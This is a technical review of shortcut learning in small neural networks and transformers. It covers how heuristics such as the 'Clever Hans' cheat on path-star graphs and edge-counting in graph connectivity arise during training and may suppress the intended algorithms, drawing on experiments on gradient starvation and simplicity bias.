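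The weights in layer 1 depend only on distance, so what the model learns at position 10 applies at every position. Attending one place back from the start finds the target, and attending one place back from the end of an edge finds the node that the edge leaves. Once layer 1 does both, layer 2's task is much easier. The proof then keeps layer 1 fixed and shows that training on the first step teaches layer 2 to match equal labels and ignore position 9.

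This looks like subtask decomposition on a very small scale. The model first learns to copy the target from the prompt, which takes no lookups, and then adds a single lookup. Copying the target is one of the shortcuts Frydenlund noted in the original task, but here it teaches the model part of the intended skill.

### Is the cheat behind the misdirected gradient?

Huang and colleagues find that under next-token prediction, training initially moves layer 1 in the wrong direction. The first step now trains layer 1 only through layer 2. Before layer 2 has learned anything, it weights all ten positions equally, so the prediction averages what layer 1 has gathered at each position.

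The correct answer, 6, is somewhere in the edge list and never at position 9. The quickest way to make 6 more likely is to attend more to the edge list and less to position 9, which is one place back from the start. In their calculation, the effects on positions 1 to 8 cancel out on average. Position 10 contributes −1/100 to the pull towards one place back, and position 9 contributes +1/648. The total is negative, so training weakens the connection that the backward search needs.

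The misdirected signal comes from the untrained second layer, not from a learned cheat. The calculation is for a model that has learned nothing, and it includes only the loss on the first step. A model trained on the first step alone would get the same signal, and such models do fail on shuffled path-star graphs. The theorem therefore gives limited support to the symptom view, though Huang and colleagues present their work as an explanation of why multi-token prediction succeeds rather than as a judgement about the cheat.

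However, the theorem gives only the direction of training at the starting weights. Once layer 2 stops averaging all positions equally, the signal to layer 1 changes, and the proof does not rule out a later recovery. The proof also treats the model's initial probability for the correct answer as the same on every graph, although it varies with the order of the edges.

The proof's omission of the second answer token, 0, may matter more. Next-token training includes this token, and in the simplified model it is one place back from the position that predicts it, so its loss pulls layer 1 the right way. Calculated with the proof's own averages, this pull is about seven times as strong as the push from the first step. On these assumptions, complete next-token training would begin by strengthening the connection that it weakens in the theorem. The pull is partly an artefact of the simplified model,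 which puts 6 in place of the start token instead of after it. In an ordinary sequence, the target would be two places back by then. Either way, the two-layer models that Huang and colleagues trained with next-token prediction did fail, but because the proof omits the easy second token, it cannot show whether the cheat contributed to that failure.

Several other assumptions separate the proof from the experiments:

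- The second head reads from layer 1 from the outset. In the trained two-layer models it came to do so by itself, but in the larger experiments every head sits on top of the whole network.
- Layer 1 cannot use the labels at all, only distances, and the two layers train one after the other.
- The target comes immediately before the start. That is why one rule, "one place back", can both find the target and follow an edge backwards.

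The prompts in the five-arm experiment gave the start before the target instead, and three-token prediction still worked. So the larger model must have learned something more flexible than the circuit in the proof, even if it also began from the target.

### Other ways of predicting the future

The Belief State Transformer, from Hu and colleagues, has one encoder that reads the beginning of a sequence forwards and another that reads the end backwards. The model learns to use both to predict the token that follows the beginning and the token that precedes the end. It trains on every possible pair of beginning and end. When it generates text, the end is empty, and it writes from left to right like an ordinary language model.

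A belief state is a summary of the past that contains everything relevant to predicting the future. Hu and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained model of this kind must form one, whereas models trained with next-token or multi-token prediction need not.

Hu and colleagues' model learned all three of their path-star graphs: two arms of five nodes, five arms of five nodes and two arms of 20. They attribute this to the backward predictions, which keep the task from reducing to parity. On the small example graph, those include predicting 9 when the path ends in 4, and 3 when it ends in 9, 4. Each prediction takes one backward lookup and has its own training target, as in the reversed version of the task, which models learn easily. The cheat remains available for the forward predictions. So this is another, particularly direct case in which the new objective also introduces shorter searches.

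Removing either the backward encoder or the backward predictions reduced the model to guessing among the arms. Hu and colleagues also trained small networks to read the future path from the model's internal state at different points in training. Nodes near the target became readable first and nodes earlier in the path became readable later, which is the order in which a backward search would develop.

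Their experiments also included a model that had to predict the whole path at once, without seeing any of it. They call this multi-token prediction, but it is the same as teacherless training. The model learned two arms of five nodes and failed on the two larger graphs. Huang and colleagues had no trouble with five arms of five nodes, even though they kept teacher forcing and the cheat. The models and data differ too much for a strict comparison, but there is no sign in these results that removing the cheat more thoroughly works better.

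Two other methods supply some of the true tokens when predicting the future. Ahn and colleagues' joint multi-token prediction predicts 9 from the model's internal state at 7 and the true next token, 3. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* proposes next-latent prediction, which trains a small additional network to predict the transformer's next internal state from its current one and the next token. Given the state at 7 and the token 3, this network must predict the state at 3.

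In both cases, the part of the model that makes the extra prediction has no direct access to the edge list, so the state at 7 must already contain whatever that part needs about the nodes after 3. A last-minute edge lookup is therefore not enough, but a backward search is not strictly required. The state at 7 could record that 3 leads to 9 and 1 leads to 8 without recording which of them is on the way to the target. A short backward search is one way to reduce what the state has to hold, since it can leave out the other arms once the model has found the right one. These methods therefore reward partial searches less directly than masking or separate heads do.

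*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* compares all of these methods under the original conditions, with 200,000 fixed training graphs and 100 possible labels. The graphs had two arms of ten nodes, five arms of five or seven arms of seven, and each method had five runs. The multi-token methods predicted far enough ahead to reach the target from the start node. Only next-latent prediction stayed close to 100 percent on all three graphs. The Belief State Transformer solved the two smaller graphs but began to fail on the largest.

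| Method | Cheat still available for the next node? | Path-star results |
|---|---|---|
| Token masking (Frydenlund) | only when the previous node is visible | learns small graphs, gets worse with size |
| Ranking-into-the-future (Frydenlund) | yes | better than the simpler future targets, also gets worse with size |
| Two- or three-token prediction (Huang and colleagues) | yes | 100 percent on 2 × 5 and 5 × 5 |
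| Whole path at once (Hu and colleagues) | no | learns 2 × 5, fails on 5 × 5 and 2 × 20 |
| Belief State Transformer | yes | learns 2 × 5, 5 × 5, 2 × 20 and 2 × 10, begins to fail on 7 × 7 |
| Next-latent prediction | yes | close to 100 percent on 2 × 10, 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 |

The paper presents its results as inconclusive evidence that predicting internal states avoids shortcut learning better than predicting tokens, which a model can still do partly from local patterns. Its other explanation is that an internal state carries more information than a single label, so the model learns more from each training graph. With only 200,000 graphs, that could explain much of the gap. Three-token prediction worked on five-arm graphs when Huang and colleagues used a million graphs.

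These failures also limit the case for subtask decomposition. Separate heads that reach from the start node as far as the target include every shorter search, but the model still does not learn reliably when data are scarce or graphs are large.

Trelawney, a method Thankaraj and colleagues introduced in 2025, edits the training text but leaves the network and the next-token objective unchanged. It inserts a piece of the future earlier in the sequence, between special markers. On a path-star graph, this could mean writing 9 before 3. The model would then have to produce 9 with one backward lookup, and could find 3 with one more. After writing 3, it could still use the forward lookup from 3 to 9, so any success would again come from the added practice at backward lookup rather than from removing the shortcut.

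Adding targets has a cost in ordinary language modelling. Teoh splits the training signal of an extra head into two parts. If p is the head's prediction, x the correct token, and q the prediction that the model itself makes for that token later, when it has seen everything before it, then

$$p - x = (p - q) + (q - x)$$

The first part pulls the head towards the model's own later prediction, and the second is the error in that later prediction. In language models with up to 1.2 billion parameters, Teoh found that the second part was mostly noise and interfered with learning to predict both the next token and those further ahead. Removing it improved next-token prediction at every size tested.

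On a path-star graph, the model makes the later prediction for 9 after seeing 3, and a model with the cheat gets it right almost every time. The second part is then close to zero, so nearly all of the signal that trains the model to find 9 from 7 pushes its prediction towards the cheat's output. The cheat adds no information, because the training data would have supplied the same answer, but in this arrangement its output serves as the training target for the shorter search.

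## What decides between a shortcut and an algorithm that answer the same question?

On a path-star graph, the Clever Hans cheat and the backward search predict different tokens, so a good solver can use both. In graph connectivity, a shortcut and an algorithm are alternative ways to predict the same output. The model must predict whether a path joins each pair of nodes. It can compute which nodes each node can reach, or it can answer yes whenever both nodes have many edges. Counting edges often works on random graphs because they tend to have one large connected part that is likely to include the nodes with many edges.

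### Two triangles

A graph of six nodes can consist of two separate triangles, one joining nodes 1, 2 and 3 and the other joining nodes 4, 5 and 6. Each triangle is a clique, a group of nodes in which every node shares an edge with every other.

Let A be the adjacency matrix with 1s on the diagonal, so that a step may also stay in place. A² then counts three two-step routes from node 1 to node 2 (1-1-2, 1-2-2 and 1-3-2) and none from node 1 to node 4. The entries between the triangles are zero in every power of A, so a model that computes these powers gets every pair right.

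A model that counts edges could multiply the row totals of the two nodes. Every row of A adds up to 3, so every product is 9.

| Pair | Connected? | Two-step routes | Product of row totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | yes | 3 | 9 |
| 1 and 4 | no | 0 | 9 |

The edge-count rule has to give the same answer for all 15 pairs, although 6 are connected and 9 are not.

### Right on random graphs, wrong on two chains

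Ye and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on random graphs of 20 nodes, in which each possible edge was present with probability 0.08. They used a billion graphs, each only once. More than 10⁵⁷ such graphs exist, so memorising the training graphs could not have helped much.

A graph counted as correct only if the model was right about every pair of nodes. The models were almost perfect on new random graphs, but their accuracy was close to zero on two separate chains of ten nodes or two separate cliques of ten. Changing the training settings or adding layers did not help.

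These models must have learned some mixture of the two rules. A model that only counted edges would make mistakes on most random graphs, because two nodes joined only to each other have one edge each, and so do many pairs of nodes that are not connected to each other.

The models also had enough layers. Ye and colleagues prove that a simplified transformer with L layers can solve connectivity on any graph whose connected nodes are at most 3^L edges apart. They call 3^L the model's capacity.

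The distance the model can cover triples with each layer. In a chain of nodes numbered 1 to 10, the model starts with a record of each node's direct neighbours. In the first layer, node 1 can attend to node 3, because both have node 2 in their records, and copy node 3's record, which includes node 4. Node 1's record now extends three edges. In the second layer, node 1 can attend to node 7, because both records include node 4, and copy a record that extends to node 10. Two layers therefore cover nine edges, the greatest distance in a chain of ten, whereas any two nodes in a clique are only one edge apart.

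Ye and colleagues also prove that if no weight is negative and the graphs are large enough, every L-layer model of this kind fails on some graph with a distance of 3^L + 1. Their trained models had the same limit. Two-layer models were at least 99 percent accurate on connected pairs up to 9 edges apart, and three-layer models on pairs up to 27 edges apart, but both were unreliable beyond that. An ordinary two-layer transformer also had a limit of nine edges.

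### An algorithmic part and a heuristic part

To find out why capable models fail, Ye and colleagues analysed a disentangled transformer, which stores each layer's output next to its input instead of adding the two. Their two main assumptions were that no weight is negative and that every layer treats all nodes alike, so that relabelling the nodes of a graph only relabels the output. The second assumption suits the task because labels carry no information about connectivity, but ordinary training does not guarantee it.

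Under these assumptions, the weights in each layer split into two parts. In a one-layer model for eight-node graphs, the attention weights form a table of 256 numbers, but the assumptions leave only eight of them free to vary. Four belong to a part that depends on which nodes share edges, and four to a part that treats every pair of nodes the same. For the weights that compare the edges of node i with those of node j, the attention score is

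$$s_{ij} = a\,(A^2)_{ij} + b\,d_i d_j$$

where dᵢ is the row total for node i. The term with a counts routes, and stacking layers turns it into higher powers of A. Ye and colleagues call this the algorithmic channel. The term with b is the product of edge counts, which they call the heuristic channel.

In the two triangles, the score is 3a + 9b for a connected pair and 9b for an unconnected one. The theory treats any score above zero as a prediction that the nodes are connected, so even a small positive b makes the prediction wrong for every unconnected pair.

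Ye and colleagues trained their models without imposing either assumption, but the weights still ended up close to this form. They could therefore measure each part's share of the weights during training. In a one-layer model, both shares grew for about the first 200 of 10,000 steps, then the heuristic share shrank while the algorithmic share kept growing.

### What makes the heuristic grow

A formula for the slope of the loss explains these two phases. Let pᵢⱼ be the probability that the model gives to "connected" for a pair of nodes, and let Dᵢⱼ be how fast the pair's score rises as the heuristic weight increases. The slope of the loss with respect to the heuristic weight is then proportional to

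$$\sum_{\text{not connected}} D_{ij} \;-\; \sum_{\text{connected}} \frac{1-p_{ij}}{p_{ij}}\, D_{ij}$$

averaged over the training graphs. The first sum is a penalty for false connections. The second is a reward for raising the scores of connected pairs that the model still underrates. Training shrinks the heuristic when the penalty is larger and increases it when the reward is larger.

For the two triangles, the answer is a table of 36 entries, half of which are "connected" if each node counts as connected to itself. In a one-layer model, the heuristic raises all 36 scores at the same rate, so D can be set to 1.

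| Probability given to connected pairs | Reward | Penalty | Effect on the heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 162 | 18 | grows |
| 0.5 | 18 | 18 | none |
| 0.9 | 2 | 18 | shrinks |

Early in training, the model scores all the connected pairs too low, so anything that raises scores reduces the loss. Once the algorithmic part predicts those pairs well, raising their scores further barely reduces the loss, but raising the scores of unconnected pairs still increases it.

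The reward persists for connected pairs beyond the model's capacity. The algorithmic part gives them a score of zero, however large its weights, so only the heuristic can raise their probability. A connected pair with a probability of 0.01 has a factor of 99 in the formula, enough to cancel the penalty from 99 unconnected pairs. If training includes many connected pairs beyond the model's capacity, the heuristic stays.

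Ye and colleagues prove this for individual graphs, starting from a model with no heuristic part. Connected graphs with distances beyond the model's capacity make the heuristic grow, while disconnected graphs within capacity suppress it if the penalty exceeds the reward. Connected graphs can never suppress it, because "yes" is the right answer for every pair of nodes in them.

The theorem does not fully explain the main experiment. With 20 nodes and an edge probability of 0.08, an average graph has about four nodes with no edges, so very few of the training graphs can have been connected. The heuristic must have grown mainly because of disconnected graphs that contained a long connected part. The formula covers these graphs, but both the penalty and the reward apply to them, and the theorem does not establish which is larger.

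Another theorem, that training removes the heuristic completely, assumes that the penalty still exceeds the reward once training settles, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The evidence that out-of-reach examples sustain the heuristic is therefore mostly experimental.

### Training only on graphs within capacity

If out-of-reach pairs sustain the heuristic, removing them from the training data should eliminate it, even though counting edges is still just as easy. Ye and colleagues tested this first on the one-layer model, whose capacity is three. When they trained it only on graphs with distances of up to three, the heuristic part never grew, and the algorithmic part came to make up almost all of the weights.

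After being retrained on random graphs with distances of up to nine, the ordinary two-layer transformer now succeeded on the two chains and did better on the two cliques.

The cutoff has to match the model's capacity, apparently because the model needs training examples up to that limit but learns poorly when some exceed it. When Ye and colleagues allowed distances of up to four in the one-layer model's training graphs, the model struggled with chains of every length they tested. With distances of up to two, it learned short chains but failed on longer ones that were still within its capacity.

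That protection need not be complete. In another experiment, Ye and colleagues varied the proportion of graphs beyond capacity. The model still answered every chain correctly as long as the algorithmic part made up more than roughly 90 percent of its weights, measured by squared size. So a network can contain a heuristic that does not affect its answers, although under the strict version of the theory, any positive score is an error.

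The results for deeper models are harder to explain. A three-layer model has a capacity of 27, and connected nodes in a 20-node graph are at most 19 edges apart, so every training graph is within capacity. Adding a layer should therefore work as well as removing the difficult graphs, but the deeper models also failed. Ye and colleagues point to the lack of examples at the limit of capacity. This might explain failures on chains, since long distances are rare in random graphs, but it does not explain failures on cliques, where every connected pair shares an edge. Examples beyond a model's capacity are probably not the only reason that models rely on edge counts.

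Chains can also be difficult when a model hasn't learned a competing rule from random graphs. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, test loss kept rising even for models trained on chains.

### Did the heuristic block the algorithm?

The symptom view correctly describes how the heuristic arises here. With two layers, the algorithm could not solve some of the training examples, so the model fitted them with the heuristic, the only way left. But the heuristic also produces wrong answers on chains and cliques that the algorithm could have solved. Removing the graphs that the algorithm could not solve fixed this without adding any new examples of the algorithm being applied, so the improvement is hard to attribute to practice on easier examples, the usual alternative explanation in the path-star experiments.

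The heuristic may not have prevented the model from learning the algorithm. Ye and colleagues prove that when the heuristic part is absent, no training graph reduces the algorithmic part, even if the graph exceeds the model's capacity. Their trained models also contained both parts. This suggests that the model learns the algorithm, but the heuristic then overrides it by adding false connections to the model's answers.

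The proof does not cover a model in which the heuristic is already strong. The factor (1 − p)/p also scales the signal that trains the algorithmic part. If the heuristic has raised a connected pair's probability to 0.9, the factor is only 0.11, and the algorithmic part receives little signal for connecting the same pair. Researchers call this kind of effect gradient starvation, and it would be a form of absorption. Restricting the data removes both possible harms at once, so separating them requires another experiment, such as deleting the heuristic part from a trained mixture and testing what remains on chains.

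### A bias that grows with every loop

In a looped transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly, it is easier to see how a rule that ignores the graph can do harm. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, studied connectivity in such a model. They trained it with a fixed number of loops, K, and then ran it for longer on harder graphs. For a simplified version, they prove that the table of connections after t loops is

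$$H_t = E + \gamma^{(3^t-1)/2}\,\left(P^{3^t} - E\right)$$

Here P is a version of A whose rows each add up to 1, and its powers spread information along the edges. Every entry of E is the same, so E contains no information about the graph. With γ = 1, the model computes only powers of P. With γ below 1, each loop also moves the output towards E, in which every pair of nodes looks equally connected.

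Training sets γ so that, after K loops, the weight on the part that depends on the graph is

$$\frac{\kappa}{\kappa + \delta}$$

where κ is the average number of separate components in a training graph beyond the first, and δ is the error that remains after 3^K steps along the edges. If K loops resolve every training graph, δ is zero and the weight is 1. Any graph left unresolved reduces it. As in Ye and colleagues' model, the part that ignores the graph comes from examples that the algorithm cannot finish.

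During training, the effect may be too small to notice. Suppose the weight is 0.99 after the three loops used in training. By the formula, it falls to 0.91 after five loops and 0.43 after seven. More loops let the model connect nodes that are further apart, but they also add to the bias until unconnected nodes look connected. Yang and colleagues trained a three-loop model on paths of four nodes and tested it on two separate paths of 16. It found every connection correctly with six loops and failed with fewer or more. If γ were exactly 1, extra loops would never create a false connection, because the entries between separate components are zero in every power of P.

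Training with more loops leaves less error and so brings γ closer to 1, but it can fail for another reason. If γ starts at 0.96, the initial weight on the part that depends on the graph is about 0.20 with four loops but less than one in a million with six, so almost no signal reaches the six-loop model's weights. Yang and colleagues found that four-loop models converged from this start, while six- and eight-loop models stayed near their initial loss. With a larger training budget, the six-loop model also solved all the harder test graphs. When γ started closer to 1, all three models solved them on the smaller budget. Greater depth therefore helps only if training can make use of it. This might also be relevant to the failure of Ye and colleagues' deeper models, although the architectures differ.

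The analysis assumes a simple form of attention, a symmetrical starting point and training on the full distribution of graphs instead of a sample.

### When both rules fit every example

In the connectivity experiments, the heuristic reduces a loss that the algorithm cannot reduce. A model can also settle on a shortcut when the intended rule fits the training data equally well. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) studies this in a copying task with no graph. A trigger token appears twice in a sequence, and at its second appearance the model has to output the token that followed its first appearance.

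The intended rule is to find the earlier trigger with an induction head. The Clever Hans cheat relies on the same mechanism, so whether an induction head counts as a shortcut depends on what the task is meant to teach.

In training, the stretch of irrelevant tokens before the first trigger was always as long as the stretch between the answer and the second trigger. The answer was therefore always at the midpoint, and a model could find it by position alone. In the test, the two stretches had different lengths. With T for the trigger, A for the answer and x for irrelevant tokens, two sequences might be:

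```
position   1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9
training   x  x  x  T  A  x  x  x  T
test       x  T  A  x  x  x  x  x  T
```

The position rule outputs the fifth token in both cases, which is correct only in training.

Kawata and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer's choice depends on how varied the lengths are. If q(ℓ) is the share of training sequences whose stretches have length ℓ, they measure variety with the ratio

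$$R = \frac{\max_\ell\; q(\ell)/\ell}{\sum_\ell\; q(\ell)/\ell}$$

A lower R means that stretch lengths vary more. If every stretch has three tokens, R is 1. If lengths from three to eight are equally common, R is about 0.27. The model learns the intended rule when R is below a threshold roughly inversely proportional to the number of different trigger tokens, and fails on some test sequences when R is well above that threshold.

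The ratio compares the strengths of the two rules in the model's weights. The position rule needs a separate link for each length, such as from position 9 to position 5 for one length and from position 11 to position 6 for the next. Only sequences of that length train each link. The trigger rule is the same at every length, so all the sequences strengthen it. But it needs a link for each kind of trigger, so it is harder to learn when there are more kinds. The division by ℓ is there because an untrained model spreads its attention over the whole sequence, so each token contributes less when the sequence is long.

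Longer sequences can therefore be more useful than a wider range. The number of lengths required grows exponentially with the number of triggers if the shortest stretch is one token, but only linearly if the shortest stretch is about as long as the number of triggers. Longer sequences take more computation, however. Kawata and colleagues calculate that the mixture requiring the least computation includes each length in proportion to its size. With four triggers, 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent of the sequences would have stretches of one, two, three and four tokens, respectively.

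The experiments show the same trend. In models trained on a narrow range of lengths, many errors were copies of the token at the midpoint, and these errors became rarer as the range widened. A three-layer transformer with standard training behaved similarly, though the change was more gradual.

More variety only divides the position rule's signal among more links; the rule still fits every training example. Even the model trained on a single length had some of the intended rule in its weights, but the stronger position rule overrode it, as the shortcut did with connectivity. The proof covers only one large update to each set of weights, so it does not show whether the shortcut would hold the skill back over a long training run.

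This kind of variety would probably do little against the Clever Hans cheat, which looks up a node by its label and works at any position. So weakening a position rule is unlikely to be the main reason mixed arm lengths helped on path-star graphs.

### A shortcut that a large test misses

Ye's and Kawata's models revealed their shortcuts by failing on unusual inputs. The graph network in *MINAR*, which used its own distance estimates to judge reachability, did not. Its rule was

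$$\text{output} = -0.2927\,z + 2.6463$$

where z is the network's internal value for the distance. A positive output means "reachable", so the answer changes when z is about 9. The input gives every node except the source a starting distance of 1,000, and a node that the source cannot reach keeps a very large value. The two groups are usually far apart, which makes a simple cutoff enough.

The training graphs had at most six nodes. The network scored 100 percent on reachability across 300 test graphs of up to 200 nodes, including cycles, trees, random graphs and graphs with every possible edge. *MINAR* found the shortcut only by tracing which of the network's connections affected the output. Eleven of the 18,432 connections were enough to reproduce both tasks, with 98 percent accuracy on reachability. Networks trained from four other random starting points learned the same rule with different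 neurons.

Once the network can compute distances, it needs almost nothing more to determine reachability. Training also penalised the total size of the weights, which probably favoured reusing the distance over building a second search. The shortcut already satisfied the training objective, so learning the intended method would have brought little improvement.

Testing on larger graphs does not expose a rule that calls distant nodes unreachable, because distance still separates reachable nodes from unreachable ones. The edges in these graphs have lengths, so a better test would connect the source to a distant node by a single long edge. If that edge were long enough, the rule should wrongly call the node unreachable.

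## How could a learned shortcut suppress a harder skill, and has this been seen?

A learned shortcut could suppress a harder skill by lowering the loss so far that little signal remains to train the skill. It could also occupy attention heads or neurons that the skill needs. Alternatively, examples that favour the shortcut and examples that favour the skill could push the same weights in opposite directions. Researchers have looked for all three effects in controlled experiments, but mostly on images, bit strings and number sequences. None of the experiments described below used graphs, so their results apply to path-star graphs only if the same mechanism operates there.

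### When a low loss leaves little to learn from

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" for this loss of signal when frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues developed a theory of it in *Gradient Starvation* (2020).

The effect follows from the shape of the loss. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question by giving a score, and let the margin m be that score, counted as positive when it favours the right answer. The logistic loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and the size of its slope is

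$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

Training multiplies every update from that example by this factor. At a margin of 0, where the model is guessing, the factor is 0.5. At a margin of 4, it is about 0.018. If a shortcut produced the whole margin, an unlearned skill gets about 1/28 of the signal it would otherwise have had from that example, even though the skill would also have given the right answer.

Pezeshki and colleagues demonstrated this with two classes of points on a plane. A small network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates when no straight line could separate the classes. After the researchers shifted the points slightly, so that the horizontal coordinate alone could separate them, the network ignored the vertical one. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard forms of regularisation did not change this. They also proved, for a simplified network with two linked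 features, that strengthening the dominant feature weakens the network's final response to the other.

Their remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises large scores so that the model never becomes confident enough to cut off the signal. They tested it on coloured digits, where the colour usually matched the label in training but usually contradicted it in the test. Accuracy rose from 23.7 to 68.4 percent, close to the 73.0 percent of a model trained without colour. They used the test data to choose the settings, so the gain may be somewhat overstated. The improved model had also learned shape, but it had still learned the colour rule. It did as badly as the ordinary model when shown colour without shape, though it was less confident.

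Gradient starvation doesn't carry over directly to the path-star task, because the Clever Hans cheat never lowers the loss on the first step. On the later nodes, starvation would amount to absorption. On the first step, a model that guesses between two arms gives the correct node a probability of 0.5, so the slope of the loss with respect to that node's score still has a magnitude of 0.5. With five arms, the magnitude is 0.8. Each example therefore produces a large gradient on the weights, but the gradients from different examples largely cancel out unless the network already has some partial search for them to strengthen. This cancellation would happen whether or not the model had learned the cheat.

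### Planting an easy feature and a hard one

Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks to rely on the simplest feature that predicts the label. To measure the harm this does, researchers put an easy feature and a hard one in the same data and vary how often the easy one correctly predicts the label.

In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained networks on strings of bits. The label was the parity of one group of bits, and the parity of a smaller group, the shortcut, matched it on a fixed share λ of the examples. In one version, the label depended on ten bits and the shortcut on four. The shortcut delayed learning of the correct rule, but networks given fresh examples eventually learned it perfectly, even when the shortcut was right 99 percent of the time. The delay changed little until λ reached about 0.8, then grew sharply.

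Part of the delay follows from the same slope as before. With λ = 0.9, the best a network can do with the shortcut alone is to give the shortcut's answer a probability of 0.9. The 90 percent of examples where the shortcut is right then have a factor of 0.1, and the other 10 percent have a factor of 0.9. The average is 0.18, compared with 0.5 for a network that has learned nothing, so the hard feature gets 36 percent of its normal signal. Qiu and colleagues derive the general fraction, assuming that the rest of the network has barely begun to learn:

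$$4\lambda(1-\lambda)$$

At λ = 0.99 the signal is about 4 percent of its full strength, and at λ = 1 it is zero. The Clever Hans cheat is always right on the later nodes, so it resembles the λ = 1 case there. On the first step of a two-arm graph it does no better than chance, like a shortcut with λ = 0.5, for which the formula gives the full signal.

Qiu and colleagues also found that separate groups of neurons learned the shortcut and the correct rule. Neurons that had specialised in the shortcut remained that way, while others slowly learned the rule. They infer that a very small network might run out of neurons and never learn the rule. When the data were limited, the delay also led to worse final performance. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) describes a similar pattern for images, in which networks learned the colour of a digit quickly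 and came to rely on its shape only later.

A shortcut can delay learning of the harder skill past the end of training. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) studied a label that depends on whether two bits are equal, with a third bit, the shortcut, that usually matches the label. Earlier work had shown that when the third bit is uninformative, a two-layer network can learn the rule from a number of examples roughly proportional to the input length. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that about that many examples are not enough when the shortcut is nearly perfect. Accuracy on the examples where the shortcut is wrong falls towards zero as the input gets longer.

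Here the network lacked the hard rule at the end of training, although it could have learned that rule alone, which is not true of the first step on a shuffled path-star graph. The proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink as the input grows. When the share stays constant, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the rule and keeps the shortcut too.

### Learned but unused

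A network can also learn the hard feature but fail to use it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, studied pictures of land birds and water birds in which the background matched the bird 95 percent of the time. The network's accuracy was 73.8 percent on the combination of bird and background it classified least accurately. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 93.7 percent, nearly as good as one trained on balanced backgrounds. Even a network trained without any mismatched backgrounds scored 94 percent on grey, compared with 38.4 percent on the original pictures.

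These networks had already been trained on a large collection of photographs, so they may already have been able to recognise birds. The researchers therefore also trained networks from random weights, on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. Then they froze everything except the final layer and retrained that layer on data where the top half was uninformative. When the digit had matched the label on 95 or 99 percent of the original training images, the retrained layer recovered the harder feature almost as well as a network trained on that feature alone.

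When the match was perfect, the outcome depended on how hard the other feature was. The original networks scored zero on mismatched images. Retraining the final layer still gave high accuracy when the bottom half showed another digit or an item of clothing, but not when it showed a car or a truck. So in most of these tests the networks had learned the hard feature but didn't use it, while in the car and truck test they had learned it poorly or not at all.

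Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, found that some of the damage occurs before the last layer. They trained pairs of image networks together, with some layers shared. In one arrangement, the shared layers learned from data containing a shortcut and the rest learned from clean data, so any error that clean training could not repair was due to useful features missing from the shared layers. Early layers contributed most to encoding the shortcut, and later layers contributed most to losing the useful features. No single group of layers accounted for the whole effect. Their figures are shares of the total rise in error, so even a large share can be a small increase in error, which may be why retraining one layer worked so well for Kirichenko and colleagues.

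Models trained on path-star graphs are unlikely to have an unused solution in the layer below the final one. In the bird pictures, the background already gave a low loss, so training put little pressure on the final layer to change. On a path-star graph, the loss on the first step stays high, so if the final layer could read the correct arm from the layer below, ordinary training should quickly teach it to do so.

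### Opposed updates and limited room

*When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, 2026) directly measured whether the shortcut and the intended rule pull weights in opposite directions. Small transformers read five numbers and had to decide whether their sum was even or odd. The shortcut was to answer whether the largest number was even or odd. A run counted as a success if, at any check during training, the model was right on all 2,048 test examples where the shortcut was wrong. The table gives the share of 30 runs that succeeded.

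| How often the shortcut was right in training | One layer, one head | Two layers, two heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 33 percent | 0 percent |
| 70 percent | 7 percent | 43 percent |
| 90 percent | 0 percent | 77 percent |

A more reliable shortcut made the smaller model fail and the larger one succeed. In the small models trained with the 90 percent shortcut, the updates from ordinary examples and from exceptions remained almost exactly opposed until the end of training, with an average cosine similarity of −0.98 (−1 means opposite directions). In the larger models, it rose to −0.08.

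Chou and Hoang attribute the larger models' success to the same loss of signal that causes gradient starvation. Once the shortcut fits the ordinary examples, their gradients nearly vanish and the exceptions dominate training. In the larger models, the gradient from exceptions was about 17 times as strong by the end. A second layer may let the network learn the correct rule from that signal without first unlearning the shortcut.

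Another explanation is that the shortcut is part of the correct answer. Whether the sum is odd depends on whether the largest number is odd and whether the sum of the other four is odd, so a model with the shortcut only has to work out the other four. But the attention measurements are evidence against simple reuse of the shortcut. Trapped small models put 99 percent of their attention on the largest number, while larger models that succeeded ended at 22 percent.

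The effect of depth also depends on the task. In a similar task based on remainders after division by three, one-layer models did better than two-layer ones. Opposed updates do not fully explain failure, because the larger models trained with the 50 percent shortcut never succeeded even though the conflict between their updates mostly disappeared.

Training can also make a network less able to learn later, whatever it has learned so far. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) calls this loss of plasticity and finds that raising the learning rate again can restore much of the ability. A related problem is that networks first trained on a subset of the data end up worse. *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025) almost eliminated this problem by repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate. A path-star model that has trained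 for a long time with the cheat might be hard to teach because it has lost plasticity, even if the cheat plays no special part.

### A token the shortcut cannot predict

In most of these studies, the shortcut and the skill predict the same label. The number sequences in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* are a closer analogue of the first step. In one of them, all arithmetic is modulo 127 and each term is the sum of the previous three. Starting from 1, 2, 3, the sequence continues 6, 11, 20. From 11 onwards, you can also get each term by doubling the previous term and subtracting the term four places back (for example, 2 × 6 − 1 = 11). This shortcut uses only two earlier terms instead of three, but it cannot produce the 6, which has only three terms before it.

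When the shortcut missed only the first one or three predictions, the models readily learned it but struggled to learn the original formula. When it missed nine or more, they tended to learn the original formula directly. The loss on the first prediction was present in every case, but that loss was a small part of the total when the shortcut missed only a few predictions.

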